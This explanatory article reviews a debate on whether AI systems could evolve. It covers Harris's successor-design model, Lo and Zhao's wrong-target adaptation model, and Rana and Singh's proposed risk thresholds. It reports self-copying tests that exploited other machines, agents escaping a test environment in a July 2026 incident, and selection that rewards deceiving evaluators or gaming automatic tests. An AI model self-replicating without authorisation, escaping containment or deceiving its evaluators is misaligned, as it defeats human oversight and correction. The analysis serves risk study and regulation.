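Müller and colleagues cite the self-copying tests by Pan's and Air's teams as evidence that the danger is close. They acknowledge that the ability tested did not come from evolution, but say it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. They describe Air's models as copying themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, although the models were following the researchers' instructions. The tests show that some systems could now copy themselves without human help, but they do not show that the copies would vary in useful ways or find enough machines to run on.

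The two sides also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. The reply invokes the precautionary principle and recommends planning for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that precaution can itself cause harm. In his view, opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil fuels, and opposition to genetically modified rice left children without a source of vitamin A. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk could justify an exception. The reply also relies on an "intuition" that its authors share with Hendrycks, which is a reason to investigate the danger but not a measurement of how near it is.

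Boudry maintains that present systems want only what people have programmed into them and would otherwise sit idle. A reader commenting on his essay mentions the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and calls the agents' methods functional self-preservation. The attack shows that systems selected by people can escape a restriction. But it would be evidence of selection for persistence only if agents that behaved this way left more copies as a result, and the reader doesn't suggest that they did.

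### A model of AI systems that design their successors

Kenneth Harris of University College London set out to replace verbal arguments of this kind with a mathematical model. Biological mutations are small, random and often reversible, but an AI system that designs its successor could produce something completely different from itself. Harris therefore represents possible programs as points on an endlessly branching tree. Each program suggests successors further along its branch, and no lineage returns to an earlier program.

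Two quantities determine what happens. The first, Qₙₘ, is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. It depends only on program m and the computer that runs it. The second, fₘ, is the amount of computing that people give to program m's successors, and this is its fitness. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

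yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ·fₘ·yₘ(t)

The first result is that fitness need not rise. The model allows a line in which every program designs a slightly worse successor, and if no other line exists, average fitness falls forever.

Long-run success depends on a program's whole line of descent. Harris measures this by the lineage exponent,

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

where Z(s) is the total amount of a program's descendants after s generations. It is the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation over the long run. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants 2. A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation. B's lineage is larger by the third, and after ten generations it makes up more than 99% of the total (512 units to 3). Selection can therefore favour a program that is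 poor at its own task but good at designing successors.

Harris's main result further assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy whose descendants stay just like it. The population then concentrates on the highest fitness that any reachable program has, because a good program's locked line keeps growing at the program's full fitness and loses nothing to bad redesigns. If each program instead had only a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, part of the lineage could be lost in every generation. Harris can then guarantee average growth of only η times the highest fitness.

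Reaching the highest fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris supposes that an AI system's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it. Selection then increases both. For example, a system with a capability of 7 that gains 2 points by deception gets more computing than a system with a capability of 8 that deceives nobody. Harris also shows that if the harm a system can do has no limit, the outcome can be catastrophic even though fitness reaches its maximum.

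This result bears directly on the domestication reply, because people control all reproduction in the model. Deception still spreads if it wins approval, even without blind competition or escape. But the model assumes that deception is possible and that it is rewarded. It does not estimate how often either is true of real systems, or how much evaluators could reduce the reward for deception.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. Systems could then no longer gain by flattering or misleading a person. This would not always be enough, because Ofria's test was automatic and programs still evolved to pass it. An objective test also has to measure systems under the conditions in which people will use them.

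The model leaves out several things that matter to the dispute. Its AI systems do not communicate, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to other systems or to people. They also cannot obtain computing power that nobody gave them, so the model describes only the breeder scenario.

### Faster adaptation to the wrong target

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how much faster evolution becomes when systems can learn or direct their own changes. In their model, the environment is in one of two states each generation, and the first state has probability p. Each individual chooses one of two actions. Each action succeeds in only one state, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage's behaviour is f, the share of its members that choose the first action.

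A lineage that always makes the same choice will eventually die out, even if that choice is usually right. The best long-run behaviour is to match the probability, so that f equals p. Any other behaviour reduces the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation by

p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p is 0.7 and f is 0.5, the loss is 0.082, and the lineage typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

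Lo and Zhao compare three ways of closing this gap after the environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed and better-adapted lineages gradually become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and their offspring inherit the improvement. In agent-directed evolution, individuals also decide how many variants of themselves to create, test them and keep the best.

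If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2·ln n, where n is the number of variants, so 100 variants give about twice the gain of ten. On harder problems, the gain levels off. These results support the claim by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that AI could evolve faster than organisms, at least within a model with only two actions.

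The danger arises when the variants are tested against the wrong target. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 but the test uses 0.9. A lineage that starts with f at 0.5 will move to 0.9, and its test results will improve as it does, even though its real loss of growth rises from about 8% to about 14% per generation. Having more variants only makes it reach the wrong answer sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow, so they recommend independent evaluation that keeps pace with development.

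### The premise on which the two sides part

Both sides agree that AI systems competing without human control over their reproduction would be dangerous, and both would ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about whether people now have that control. Boudry counts any human choice as breeding, even if thousands of people choose independently and some mean harm. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the situation already resembles an ecosystem because control is divided among so many people.

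A second disagreement is about whether people get what they want by choosing what to copy. The domestication reply assumes that selecting for useful and obedient systems will mostly produce them. Harris and Lo and Zhao describe conditions under which it won't, even if people keep control of copying. But such a mismatch does not by itself make systems act to persist. For example, if evaluators reward flattery, selection will produce systems that flatter, whether or not they resist being replaced. Systems that resist being replaced will spread only if that resistance, or something closely tied to it, leads people or other systems to make more copies of them.

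Whether those conditions hold can be investigated for particular systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to regulators until someone can measure it. They propose checking each AI system, together with the software around it, for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
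- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes those features, for example further training or self-modification.
- Rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales or the ability to evade removal affect which versions last.
- It has access to an environment such as a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require developers to keep lineage records that show which prompts, memories and model changes each version inherited. These records could reveal a spreading trait even if every version passed its tests. Ofria's final remedy in Avida also relied on following lines of descent.
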